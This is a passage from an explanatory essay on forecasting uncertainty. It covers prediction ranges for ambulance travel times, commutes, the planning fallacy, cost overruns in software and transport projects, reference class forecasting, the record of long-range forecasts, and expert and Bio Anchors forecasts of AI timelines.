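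### Turning past errors into a range

Most apps show a single arrival time. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) shows why that isn't enough for ambulances. Suppose a patient needs help within 12 minutes. One ambulance should arrive in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and another in 11 minutes, give or take 1. The first is faster on average, but it could take 15 minutes, so the second is the safer choice.

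They built ranges for 20,738 ambulance trips in the Skåne region of Sweden in 2020 and 2021, with a method called conformal prediction. They trained a model on 70% of the trips and set aside another 15%, about 3,100, to measure its errors. To get a 90% range from n such trips, they sorted the errors by size and took the one in position

k = ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is roughly the 2,800th smallest error, which was 8.8 minutes. Adding 8.8 minutes to each new prediction and subtracting it gives the range, so a trip predicted to take 36 minutes gets a range of about 27 to 45. On the last 15% of trips, which the researchers had not used for anything else, the ranges contained the actual time 89.1% of the time.

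The method requires only that new trips resemble the old ones, in the sense that nobody could tell from the numbers which trips came first. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. The method also works with a bad model, because the model's larger errors will produce wider ranges.

Using the same 8.8-minute margin for every trip makes the range wider than necessary for short trips and too narrow for long ones. For the longest quarter of trips, the hit rate fell to about 83%. Predicting a separate width for each trip kept the hit rate between 88.9% and 91.6% in every quarter, with ranges about three minutes wider on average.

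Abid and colleagues also tried a cruder 95% range, the average duration of all ambulance trips in Skåne plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It contained 96.5% of all trips, but only 44.2% of those on routes that ambulances had driven five times or fewer. The reported spreads imply that trips on these rare routes lasted about 96 minutes on average, which is above the range's upper limit of about 72 minutes.

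Travel times remain somewhat uncertain even for trips that are repeated often. The researchers found 234 groups of at least 20 trips on the same route at the same hour, and the typical standard deviation of travel times within a group was about 7 minutes. Weather, traffic and the circumstances of each call probably account for much of this variation.

### How much time to allow for a bad day

Road agencies publish figures that show how far a bad day departs from a normal one. The two most common ones compare the 95th percentile of travel time, which a regular commuter exceeds about once a month, with two different starting points. The Federal Highway Administration, the US government's road agency, uses these formulas:

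planning time index = 95th percentile ÷ time on an empty road

buffer index = (95th percentile − average) ÷ average

In the Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Time Reliability*, a traveler would allow 24 minutes for a trip that takes 15 minutes in light traffic and has a planning time index of 1.60. For a trip that takes 20 minutes on average and has a buffer index of 40%, the traveler would allow 28 minutes. The agency prefers these measures to the standard deviation, partly because the standard deviation treats early and late arrivals alike and the public cares much more about being late.

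Reliability can change much more than average travel times suggest. In 2000, Minnesota switched off the traffic lights that control how fast cars join the freeways around Minneapolis. Average travel times rose by 22%, but the state's measure of reliability got 91% worse.

*2025 Urban Mobility Report* (Schrank, Albert and colleagues, 2025) gives a planning time index of 1.70 for US urban freeways in 2024, up from 1.61 a year earlier. A driver who had to be on time therefore needed to allow 34 minutes for a trip that takes 20 in light traffic. On freeways and streets together, the average rush-hour trip took 26% longer than on an empty road, so a 20-minute trip would typically take about 25 minutes.

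The planning time index measures expected delays as well as uncertainty. If a road took exactly twice as long every morning as it did at night, its planning time index would be 2, even though commuters could predict their arrival to the minute. Its buffer index would be zero, so the buffer index is the better guide to how wide a range should be.

### One commute as a range

The 24-mile drive from Everett to Seattle takes 24 minutes at the speed limit. *Central Puget Sound Interstate 5*, published by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), gives the average and 95th percentile travel times for the worst part of the weekday morning rush. The buffer index in the last column follows from those two times.

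| Year | Average (minutes) | 95th percentile (minutes) | Buffer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56 | 87 | 55% |
| 2019 | 59 | 91 | 54% |
| 2020 | 34 | 77 | 126% |
| 2021 | 38 | 58 | 53% |
| 2022 | 46 | 73 | 59% |
| 2023 | 51 | 79 | 55% |

These figures don't include the 10th and 90th percentiles, so an 80% interval requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If driving times in 2023 were lognormal, an average of 51 minutes and a 95th percentile of 79 imply a median of 49 minutes and an 80% interval of 34 to 71 minutes, a width ratio of 2.1. A bell curve with the same two figures gives 29 to 73 minutes and a ratio of 2.5. The lognormal is more plausible, because a traffic jam can lengthen the drive by much more than clear roads can shorten it.

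This is the right range for someone who knows only that they will make the drive on some weekday morning in 2023. A driver who checks live traffic before leaving can give a narrower range.

Except in 2020, the buffer index stayed between 53% and 59%, even though the average fell from 59 minutes to 38 and then rose to 51. The spread changed roughly in proportion to the average, so a width ratio of about 2 would have been right in each of those years. But a commuter also has to centre the range correctly. The same lognormal calculation for 2019 gives an 80% interval of 39 to 82 minutes. Only 10% of trips should take less than 39 minutes, but judging by the 2021 figures, about 60% did that year. The pandemic had sent many commuters home to work, which they could not have predicted from hundreds of earlier trips.

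Google had the same problem when worldwide traffic fell by up to half in early 2020. It changed its models to give more weight to traffic data from the previous two to four weeks and less to anything older. A forecaster who gets one outcome in ten years can't recover from a change like this within weeks, the way forecasters with plenty of recent outcomes can.

### The planning fallacy

People drive the same commute hundreds of times but rarely write a second thesis. They usually plan a project by imagining its steps and adding up the time. They expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late, an error that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979.

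For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses to predict when they would be done. The students also predicted when they would finish "if everything went as well as it possibly could" and "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 |
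| Prediction | 33.9 |
| Worst case | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished their theses by the date they had predicted, and the average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate.

A rough 80% interval for how long these theses took is about 22 to 100 days, with the upper end about 4.6 times the lower. This assumes lognormal times with an average of 55.5 days and treats 33.9 days as the 30th percentile, although each student had a different predicted date. In the students' own ranges, the worst case was on average only about 1.8 times the best case.

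*It's About Time* (1995), by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, reports a study that asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. By those dates, 13%, 19% and 45% of them had finished. Asking for probabilities avoids the vagueness of "as poorly as it possibly could". People often name an early date to motivate themselves, so some students may have given a goal as their 50% date, but it is hard to explain the 99% date that way.

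In another of the 1994 experiments, students thought aloud while they made their predictions. They talked mostly about their plans for the task and seldom about how long similar work had taken them before. When they recalled being late, they tended to blame something unusual, such as a broken computer, that they didn't expect to happen again. They were often right, but something else unusual would delay the next project. Asking students to remember past projects didn't help much unless they also had to explain how that experience applied to the new one. People predicting someone else's completion time were less optimistic, presumably because they weren't absorbed in the plan.

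### Software estimates

People who estimate for a living make the same mistake, but less severely. In 2003, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects and found that 60% to 80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, with an average overrun of 30% to 40%.

Jørgensen has also studied the ranges that software professionals put around their estimates of effort, usually in work-hours. In the research he has summarised, ranges that professionals were 90% sure of contained the actual effort about 60% to 70% of the time. People do worse than that on general-knowledge questions in the laboratory.

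*Better Sure than Safe?* (2004), by Jørgensen, Karl Halvor Teigen and Moløkken, suggests one reason why experience doesn't fix this. When they asked software managers to compare developers who gave narrow and wide ranges, the managers tended to prefer the narrow ranges and to take a wide range as a sign that the developer didn't know the job. Many kept this preference after seeing evidence that the narrow ranges were overconfident. People lost nothing by preferring the narrow wrong answer in Yaniv and Foster's United Nations example, but a developer who gives managers like these an honest range may lose the work.

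Progress on a project may also reduce uncertainty less than people expect. Software engineers often draw a "cone of uncertainty", in which the range of possible outcomes narrows steadily as a project goes on. Todd Little tested this in *Schedule Estimation and Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty* (2006) with about a hundred projects at Landmark Graphics, which made software for the oil industry. The ratios of actual to estimated duration roughly followed a lognormal distribution, with many moderate overruns and a few very large ones. The range of these ratios was nearly the same late in a project as at the start.

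The uncertainty shrank in absolute terms because less work remained. But if Little's result holds elsewhere, a team that estimates it has two months left needs the same width ratio around that estimate as it needed around its first estimate of a year. His projects all came from one company, so other companies' estimates may be better or worse.

### Large projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared the actual costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The table gives the paper's averages and standard deviations, followed by an 80% range calculated from them assuming a lognormal distribution.

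| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation | 80% range, as a multiple of the budget | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 points | 0.85 to 1.60 | 1.9 |
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 points | 1.00 to 1.95 | 2.0 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 points | 0.69 to 2.14 | 3.1 |

The ratios for roads and rail are about the same as for the Seattle commute. The main problem with rail budgets is where the range sits. It starts at the official budget, so planners had budgeted for close to the best outcome they could reasonably hope for. Bridges and tunnels had a much wider spread than rail but a lower average overrun, so a planner who looked only at averages would think them the safer investment.

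*Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), by Atif Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, covers 245 large dams. The dams took 8.6 years to build on average, and construction lasted 44% longer than planned.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors doubt that honest mistakes explain the transport overruns. Such mistakes should shrink as planners gain experience, but the team found no improvement in cost estimates over 70 years. They concluded that promoters often understate costs on purpose to get projects approved. If so, the planning fallacy is only part of the explanation, and teaching planners about it won't change much.

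Other researchers, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, have criticised how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. An estimate made at the decision to build may describe a smaller project than the one people later choose to build. If a town approves a station with two platforms and then asks for four, the extra cost doesn't show that the first estimate was wrong. This is a fair objection to calling the whole difference a forecasting error. But it matters less to a taxpayer who wants to know at approval what the final bill will be, because possible changes to the plan are part of the uncertainty about that bill.

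Computer projects have the longest tail of cost overruns. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give an average overrun of 73% for information technology projects. Only 18% went over budget by 50% or more, but those went over by 447% on average. The other 82% must have averaged about 9% under budget. A manager could run several of these projects without trouble and reasonably conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

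If the tail follows a power law, a common model for very uneven quantities, those figures imply that about 12% of projects cost at least twice their budget and about 3% at least five times. The 90th percentile is about 2.3 times the budget. If the 10th percentile is about three quarters of the budget, which is only a guess, the width ratio is about 3. The ratio leaves out the worst tenth of projects, which account for most of the losses.

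### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman learned about the planning fallacy from his own project. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. As he and Dan Lovallo recount in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar groups had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he wrote his own estimate but hadn't thought to use it. The team finished eight years later.

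Kahneman calls an estimate based on a project's plan an inside view, and one based on how similar projects turned out an outside view. Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a group of finished projects similar to the new one and divides each project's actual duration or cost by the original estimate. The forecaster then multiplies the new project's estimate by each ratio to see how long it would take, or how much it would cost, if its estimate were off by the same proportion.

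Suppose a company expects to replace its payroll system in 10 months, and that the ratios of actual to estimated time for nine earlier projects of this kind were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.5. The middle ratio is 1.5, so the corrected median is 15 months. The lowest and highest ratios give a range of 9 to 45 months.

That is an 80% range. If the new project is no different in kind from the other nine, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions: below all nine, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above all nine. It therefore has a 10% chance of falling below the range and a 10% chance of falling above it. The ambulance ranges use the same reasoning, with thousands of cases instead of nine.

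By the same reasoning, the range from the lowest to the highest of n past cases should contain the next one with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so a forecaster needs three cases for a 50% range and nine for an 80% range. With only one case, the range is a single point and the probability is zero, so the forecaster needs some other assumption to give a range.

Abandoned projects also belong in the reference class. By the expert's figures, a curriculum team had a 60% chance of finishing at all, so its median completion time was near the late end of the seven-to-ten-year range and its 80% interval had no upper limit. A forecaster who counted only finished curricula would have given a range that ended at ten years.

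Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a more flexible version that keeps some of the planners' own judgment. The forecaster starts with the average for the class and moves part of the way towards the planners' estimate, depending on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past. Suppose similar projects took 24 months on average, the planners say 10, and the correlation between estimates and outcomes has been 0.4. The corrected estimate is

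24 + 0.4 × (10 − 24) = 18.4 months

If past estimates had been worthless, the correlation would be zero and the answer would be 24 months. This version makes sense when the planners know something specific, such as that the new project is unusually small, but it is easier to abuse because planners tend to think their own project is special.

The British government adopted reference class forecasting for transport in 2004. Its guidance, which Flyvbjerg helped to write, lists how much to add to a budget depending on how sure the government wants to be that the money will be enough:

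| Chance that the budget is enough | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15% | +40% | +23% |
| 80% | +32% | +57% | +55% |
| 90% | +45% | +68% | +83% |

The additions for a 50% chance are very close to the medians implied by the lognormal ranges for Flyvbjerg's 258 projects. The additions for a 90% chance are lower than the tops of those ranges, which suggests the ranges are somewhat too wide.

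Edinburgh was an early user of the method, for a planned tram line. The planners estimated £255 million and added about a quarter for surprises, which made £320 million. Adding 40% to the original estimate, the figure for rail, gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget. Adding 57% instead gave about £400 million for an 80% chance. By this method, the planners' £320 million was probably too low. The line that opened in 2014 cost about £776 million, but it combined parts of two planned lines, so its cost is not a direct test of the forecast.

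The most serious criticism of the method is that the choice of class can determine the result. A tram is a railway, but building one mostly means digging up streets and moving the pipes under them. If the reviewers had classed the project as a road, an 80% chance of staying within budget would have required only £337 million. Neither class is plainly wrong, yet their estimates differ by about £64 million, a fifth of the planners' whole budget.

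A narrower class resembles the new project more closely but provides fewer cases for estimating its range. There may be thousands of construction projects on record, a few dozen trams, and only two or three trams in old cities with narrow streets. A class can also be too broad, as with the Swedish ambulances, where the range based on all trips failed on the rare long routes.

When there are many past cases, forecasters can compare classes by hiding some outcomes and checking which class predicts them best. When there are few, the choice depends on judgment, and people can argue for whichever class gives the answer they want, as in Alexander's "reference class tennis". Even so, the method improves on the usual practice. The tram's planners had to defend their £320 million figure against both classes, which implied that it was too low for 80% confidence.

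The method can also change the behaviour it measures. If an official adds 57% to every rail budget, promoters who want approval have a reason to start with a lower figure. Contractors who know about the larger budget may find ways to spend it. Past overruns would then be a poor guide to future ones, much as traffic in 2019 was a poor guide to traffic in 2021.

### Width ratios compared

The next table compares these domains. All the width ratios are derived. The ambulance ratio converts the 90% margin to an 80% margin by assuming a bell curve, then applies it to the median trip of 31 minutes. For roads, rail, bridges and computer projects, the ratio compares final cost with budget, because the sources give better figures for cost than for time. The hit rates and most of the case counts come from measurements. The commute count assumes about 250 working days a year, and durations given only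 as "years" or "months to years" are rough descriptions.

The rows also differ in what the forecaster knows. The ambulance range is based on the route, the hour and a trained model, while the thesis range is the same for every student, whatever each one predicted. A range that used each student's own estimate would probably be narrower.

| Domain | Typical duration | Width ratio of an 80% range | Hit rate of stated ranges | Comparable past cases |
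|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance trip in Skåne | 31 minutes | about 1.6 | 89% for a computer's 90% ranges | 20,738 |
| Everett to Seattle, morning rush | 51 minutes | 2.1 | no ranges stated | about 250 a year |
| Student thesis | 55 days | about 4.6 | 45% finished by dates they were 99% sure of (other student projects) | 37 |
| Computer projects | months to years | about 3 | 60% to 70% for 90% ranges of effort | thousands |
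| Roads | years | 1.9 | single budgets only | 167 |
| Rail | years | 2.0 | single budgets only | 58 |
| Bridges and tunnels | years | 3.1 | single budgets only | 33 |
| New school curriculum | 7 to 10 years, if finished | no upper end | the team's 18 to 30 months missed | a few, from one expert's memory |

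## How long-range forecasts have turned out

Most of the projects in the last table finished within about ten years. Forecasts for 25 years ahead are harder to check, and few of the old ones came with a range or a probability. The record of those few is mixed. Some experts forecast the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years far better than chance, but the actual figure fell within the range of the official scenarios for American energy only about one time in seven.

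### Why few old forecasts can be graded

In Open Philanthropy's 2019 review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser explained why usable records are scarce. Many old forecasts are worded too loosely to grade. For example, someone forecast in 1977 that cars in the US would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon. The forecast gave no confidence level for that range, and a judge would have to decide whether it meant every car on the road or only new ones.

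Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to grade. Open Philanthropy points out that the figures needed may be secret or untrustworthy, and that an agency that measured something reliably when the forecast was made may have stopped by the time it falls due.

Researchers also have little reason to start a study that they can't finish for 25 years. The best record of forecasts that long comes from a few questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock added, in 1988 and 1997, to his long-running tests of political experts on events one to five years away. Few people expected the answers to show any skill, so he asked the questions only sporadically and the forecasters had to rush their answers.

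### Nuclear weapons and borders

After the last 25-year period ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded those answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people had taken part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly declare itself one, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would move or regions would secede. Tetlock had chosen subjects that change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" would always be right.

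The table gives average Brier scores. The Brier score of a forecast is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows what a forecaster would have scored if they had known in advance what share of the events would happen, but not which ones.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Experts | Non-experts | Knowing only the share |
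|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts' error scores on both subjects were about two and a half times as high at 25 years as at 5. Some of that increase arises because more of the events happen in a longer period, which leaves more to get wrong. The last column allows for this by comparing the experts with the imaginary forecaster. At 25 years, the nuclear experts still had only half the imaginary forecaster's error. The border experts had about a third less error than the imaginary forecaster at 5 years but only about a tenth less at 25, and they did no better than people from other fields.

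Nuclear experts gave the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers an average 72% chance of doing so within 25 years, and gave the others 9%. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts' corresponding averages were closer together, at 37% and 14%. One nuclear expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

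This is real evidence of skill, but there isn't much of it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the last two count twice because both groups answered questions about them. Tetlock and colleagues compared scores across 126 combinations of country and period, but a group that happened to worry about the right three countries would score well across the whole set. They also concede that they had chosen easy questions in a calm period of history.

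A single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2022 at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no weapon was used. If one had been, they would have scored worse, especially under the log score.

Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too slowly as the period grew longer. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening within T periods is

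P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more gave a lower 25-year figure than a constant risk implies, although the nuclear experts came closer. A smaller increase can be reasonable if the danger is expected to fade, but Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stay too close to their first number. People who did the same when forecasting a date would put too little probability on the decades after the first few years.

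Estimates of how much further ahead such forecasts could be useful are mostly guesswork. By extending the trend in the scores, the team projected that border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% every time at just over 50 years, while nuclear forecasts would stay better than that for a century. These projections are based on three forecast horizons, all from the same period of history.

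### Energy forecasts

Energy forecasters have a much longer record because the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published projections almost every year since 1982. Each report gives a main projection and several alternative scenarios. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compared both with actual outcomes for 18 quantities, including oil prices and electricity sales.

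In EIA reports published between 2003 and 2014, the actual figure fell between the highest and lowest scenarios only 13.7% of the time, averaged over horizons of two to nine years. The EIA gives no probability for its scenarios and doesn't intend them as an 80% range. Each scenario usually changes one or two assumptions, such as a policy or the rate of economic growth, while in reality many things change together. But the agency has written that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections" with these scenarios, so readers could easily mistake them for a range of likely outcomes.

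Kaack and her colleagues used the agency's past forecast errors to build better ranges. For a forecast five years ahead, they measured the spread of the errors in earlier five-year forecasts and put a bell curve of that width around the new forecast. The Swedish ambulance researchers did something similar with thousands of trips, but Kaack's team had 31 past errors for the shortest horizons and 19 for twelve years ahead. Many of these errors came from overlapping periods.

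The next table converts their figures for the spread into 80% ranges and divides the upper bound by the lower. For prices, the calculation assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 1.8 | 4.4 | 11.9 |
| Natural gas price | 1.8 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| US oil production | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Total energy consumption | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
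| Electricity sales | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.23 |

If the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecasts an oil price of $80 in ten years, its track record supports an 80% range of about $23 to $276. For electricity sales, the range is roughly 10% either side of the forecast. The subject matters more than the horizon, since the EIA could forecast electricity sales ten years ahead far more precisely than next year's oil price.

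Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Their spread was about four times as large at ten years as at one year for oil prices, and about five times as large for electricity sales. If each year had added an independent random error of the same size, the spread would have grown by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The faster growth suggests that errors in one year tended to continue into the next, as they would if the agency had the trend wrong.

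Kaack and colleagues tested several methods on data they had not used to build the ranges. Bell curves based on past errors did significantly better than the scenarios on the continuous ranked probability score. They published these scores instead of hit rates, so we can't tell from the test how often an 80% range of this kind contains the outcome.

Past errors were a good guide to the width of the ranges but a poor guide to their centre. For 16 of the 18 quantities, correcting the main projection for its past bias made it worse. The agency forecast coal prices too high for many years and then too low for many years, for example, so a correction based on the first period would have made the forecasts in the second worse. Projects, however, run late so regularly that a planner should move the median. Shifting a forecast because earlier ones came out too early or too late requires evidence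 that the bias is stable.

### Population projections

Population is easier to forecast because most of the people who will be adults in 25 years are already alive. A 1980 forecast listed by Open Philanthropy was that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 4% too high. But it overestimated the increase by more than a tenth, which is a fairer measure because the forecasters already knew the 1975 figure.

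Forecasts for single countries are less accurate because migration and sudden changes in birth rates don't average out. In *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a US National Research Council panel found that past country projections had missed by an average of about 5% after 5 years and about 17% after 30 years.

These errors are for single-number forecasts. The United Nations has also long published high and low variants, which assume half a child more or fewer per woman, but it gives no probability that the outcome will fall between them. It began publishing ranges with stated probabilities only in the 2010s, so nobody can calculate their 25-year hit rate until the late 2030s.

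### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Scientists kept their range for it almost unchanged for four decades, and governments used that range throughout. Unlike a timeline forecast, the range is for a quantity, and no single event will reveal the true value, but its history shows how a wide range can narrow after a long time.

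The first estimate in the table comes from a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The others come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

| Year | Range | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | "probable error" of 1.5°C around 3°C |
| 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | none |
| 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | at least 66% |
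| 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | at least 66% |
| 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | at least 66% |

Statisticians traditionally use "probable error" for a 50% range, though Charney's committee may have meant it more loosely. The IPCC gave the same range for years before it attached a probability, so the 2013 range has a clearer meaning than the identical one from 1990.

The width made a large practical difference. If S is the sensitivity and the air held 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industry, the concentration that eventually causes 2°C of warming is

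C = 280 × 2^(2/S)

This calculation ignores greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The limit is about 706 parts per million with a sensitivity of 1.5°C, and about 381 with a sensitivity of 4.5°C, a level the atmosphere passed around 2006. A government therefore couldn't tell from the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C whether the world had already passed the limit or had decades left.

The wide range for climate sensitivity was still useful, because even the low end meant that continued emissions would change the climate, and the high end gave a reason to act early. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the official range was as wide as it had been in 1979. They didn't need to know the exact sensitivity, much as the government in the five-year example could decide to start its programme without knowing the year.

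Combining different kinds of evidence finally narrowed the range. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues brought together research on how clouds and other parts of the climate respond to warming, temperature records since the nineteenth century, and evidence from ancient climates such as the last ice age. Each kind of evidence left much uncertainty on its own, but few values fitted all three. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and the IPCC's 2021 range is close to it.

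If three kinds of evidence are independent and their bell curves are equally wide, combining them gives a curve 1/√3, or about 58%, as wide as each original. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, the combined range will be too narrow, so Sherwood's team spent much of its effort checking how far the errors might be connected.

In 2013, the IPCC gave at least a 66% chance that climate sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The 2021 assessment puts that chance at roughly 90%, so if it is right, the old range was probably wider than it needed to be. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but a committee that has to agree on a range, and can check it against decades of argument, may sometimes make it too wide.

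### Milestones in AI

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Scott Alexander graded the answers for Asterisk in 2023. He counted six milestones that AI had reached before the experts' median date and six that came late or were overdue. Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside what he called the experts' 90% confidence intervals.

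Those ranges were probably 80% intervals, because the survey asked for the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and Alexander counts an event before the 10% year as a miss. One miss is a good result whether or not they were 80% intervals.

The even split between early and late is less reliable. Alexander says it is "hard and subjective" to decide when AI first achieved something, and his tables are inconsistent. The first lists two milestones as achieved: transcribing accented speech as well as a human and building a 3D model of a scene from a video. A later table, which compares the milestones with a second survey, lists both as not yet achieved. Without them, the number of early milestones falls from six to four. His dates also imply eight or nine late milestones instead of six, depending on whether he counted one with a median date of 2023 as overdue.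 One of the late milestones was only half a year late.

A fairer test looks only at the eleven milestones whose median dates had arrived by 2023. If the medians had been well placed, AI should have reached about half of these on time. By Alexander's dates, it reached two, winning at poker and writing a high school history essay. It had also already reached four or six of the 21 milestones that experts expected later. The errors balanced in the total because experts expected some tasks too soon and others too late. They predicted the overall pace reasonably well but were poor at predicting which tasks would come first.

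In 2016, the median forecast was 2051 for AI matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 2066 for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal. AI systems have since become so good at mathematics that both of these distant dates now look decades too late. Nine other milestones that Alexander marked as unachieved had a median date of 2026, so a new grading could test many more of the forecasts.

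Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 experts, and the forecasts looked much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the new median, none came late, and eight of the nine came before the 10% date. Experts had expected five of them to take four to ten years, but according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT reached all five about three months after the survey closed. The experts also gave future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached.

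The lack of late milestones means little, because none of the new median dates had passed when Alexander graded the forecasts. The eight milestones that came very early are more informative. If the experts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come before their 10% date, but eight did so within about a year. However, five of those eight depended on a single product, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate mistakes.

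Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and repeat it whenever they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted dates moved back by a median of three years. Someone who always says "six years" will look brilliant if they happen to be asked six years before the event, and foolish if they are asked later. The 2016 forecasts may have done well partly because of this kind of luck.

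### The biological anchors report

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra modeled when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, which here means AI that can do everything as well as humans. Her median was about 2052, and the distribution around it was wide.

Cotra began by asking how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was based on the computing power of the human brain, and another on all the computation by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and averaged them. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" was growing, meaning the amount of computation available, adjusted for better algorithms that do more with each unit. If the requirement is R times what is available now and effective compute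 grows g times a year, the wait is

years = log R / log g

According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the calculation spans about twelve orders of magnitude, so R is roughly 10¹². Growth by that factor takes about 22 years at a rate of 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. The full model has more parts, but the example shows how strongly the date depends on the growth rate.

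Those two rates come from Alexander's 2026 assessment of the report. He says that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in an updated 2023 model, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and that it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Over five years, the first rate would produce about a 600-fold increase and the second about a 140,000-fold increase.

The later figure comes from John Crox's review of Davidson's model. When Crox put Epoch's estimates into the model, it gave a date of 2030. The comparison is less exact than it looks, because progress in algorithms is hard to measure. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for growth in raw computation, before better algorithms, so readers can easily confuse the two.

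Most of the error came from the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match an older image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower because researchers couldn't yet test their methods on such a system, so she used a rate of about 30% a year. Epoch's estimate is 200% a year. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

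When Alexander made his assessment, the median forecast was a date by which the report had given AI less than a 10% chance of arriving. If AI arrives around then, it will arrive before Cotra's 80% interval begins, even though that interval covered decades. Alexander quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had criticised the model for using fixed values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's range was wide mainly because she was unsure how much computation transformative AI would need. The range left out much of the uncertainty about how quickly that computation would become available.

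### Was the method sound?

Alexander thinks the report was wrong about the date but right about much else. Cotra had expected AI to improve mainly through more computation, and her estimate of how much companies would spend on it was close. He argues that correcting two of her numbers would have produced a forecast that still looked impressive six years later. He thinks this should encourage people who build such models, though he admits that one bad number was enough to ruin the result.

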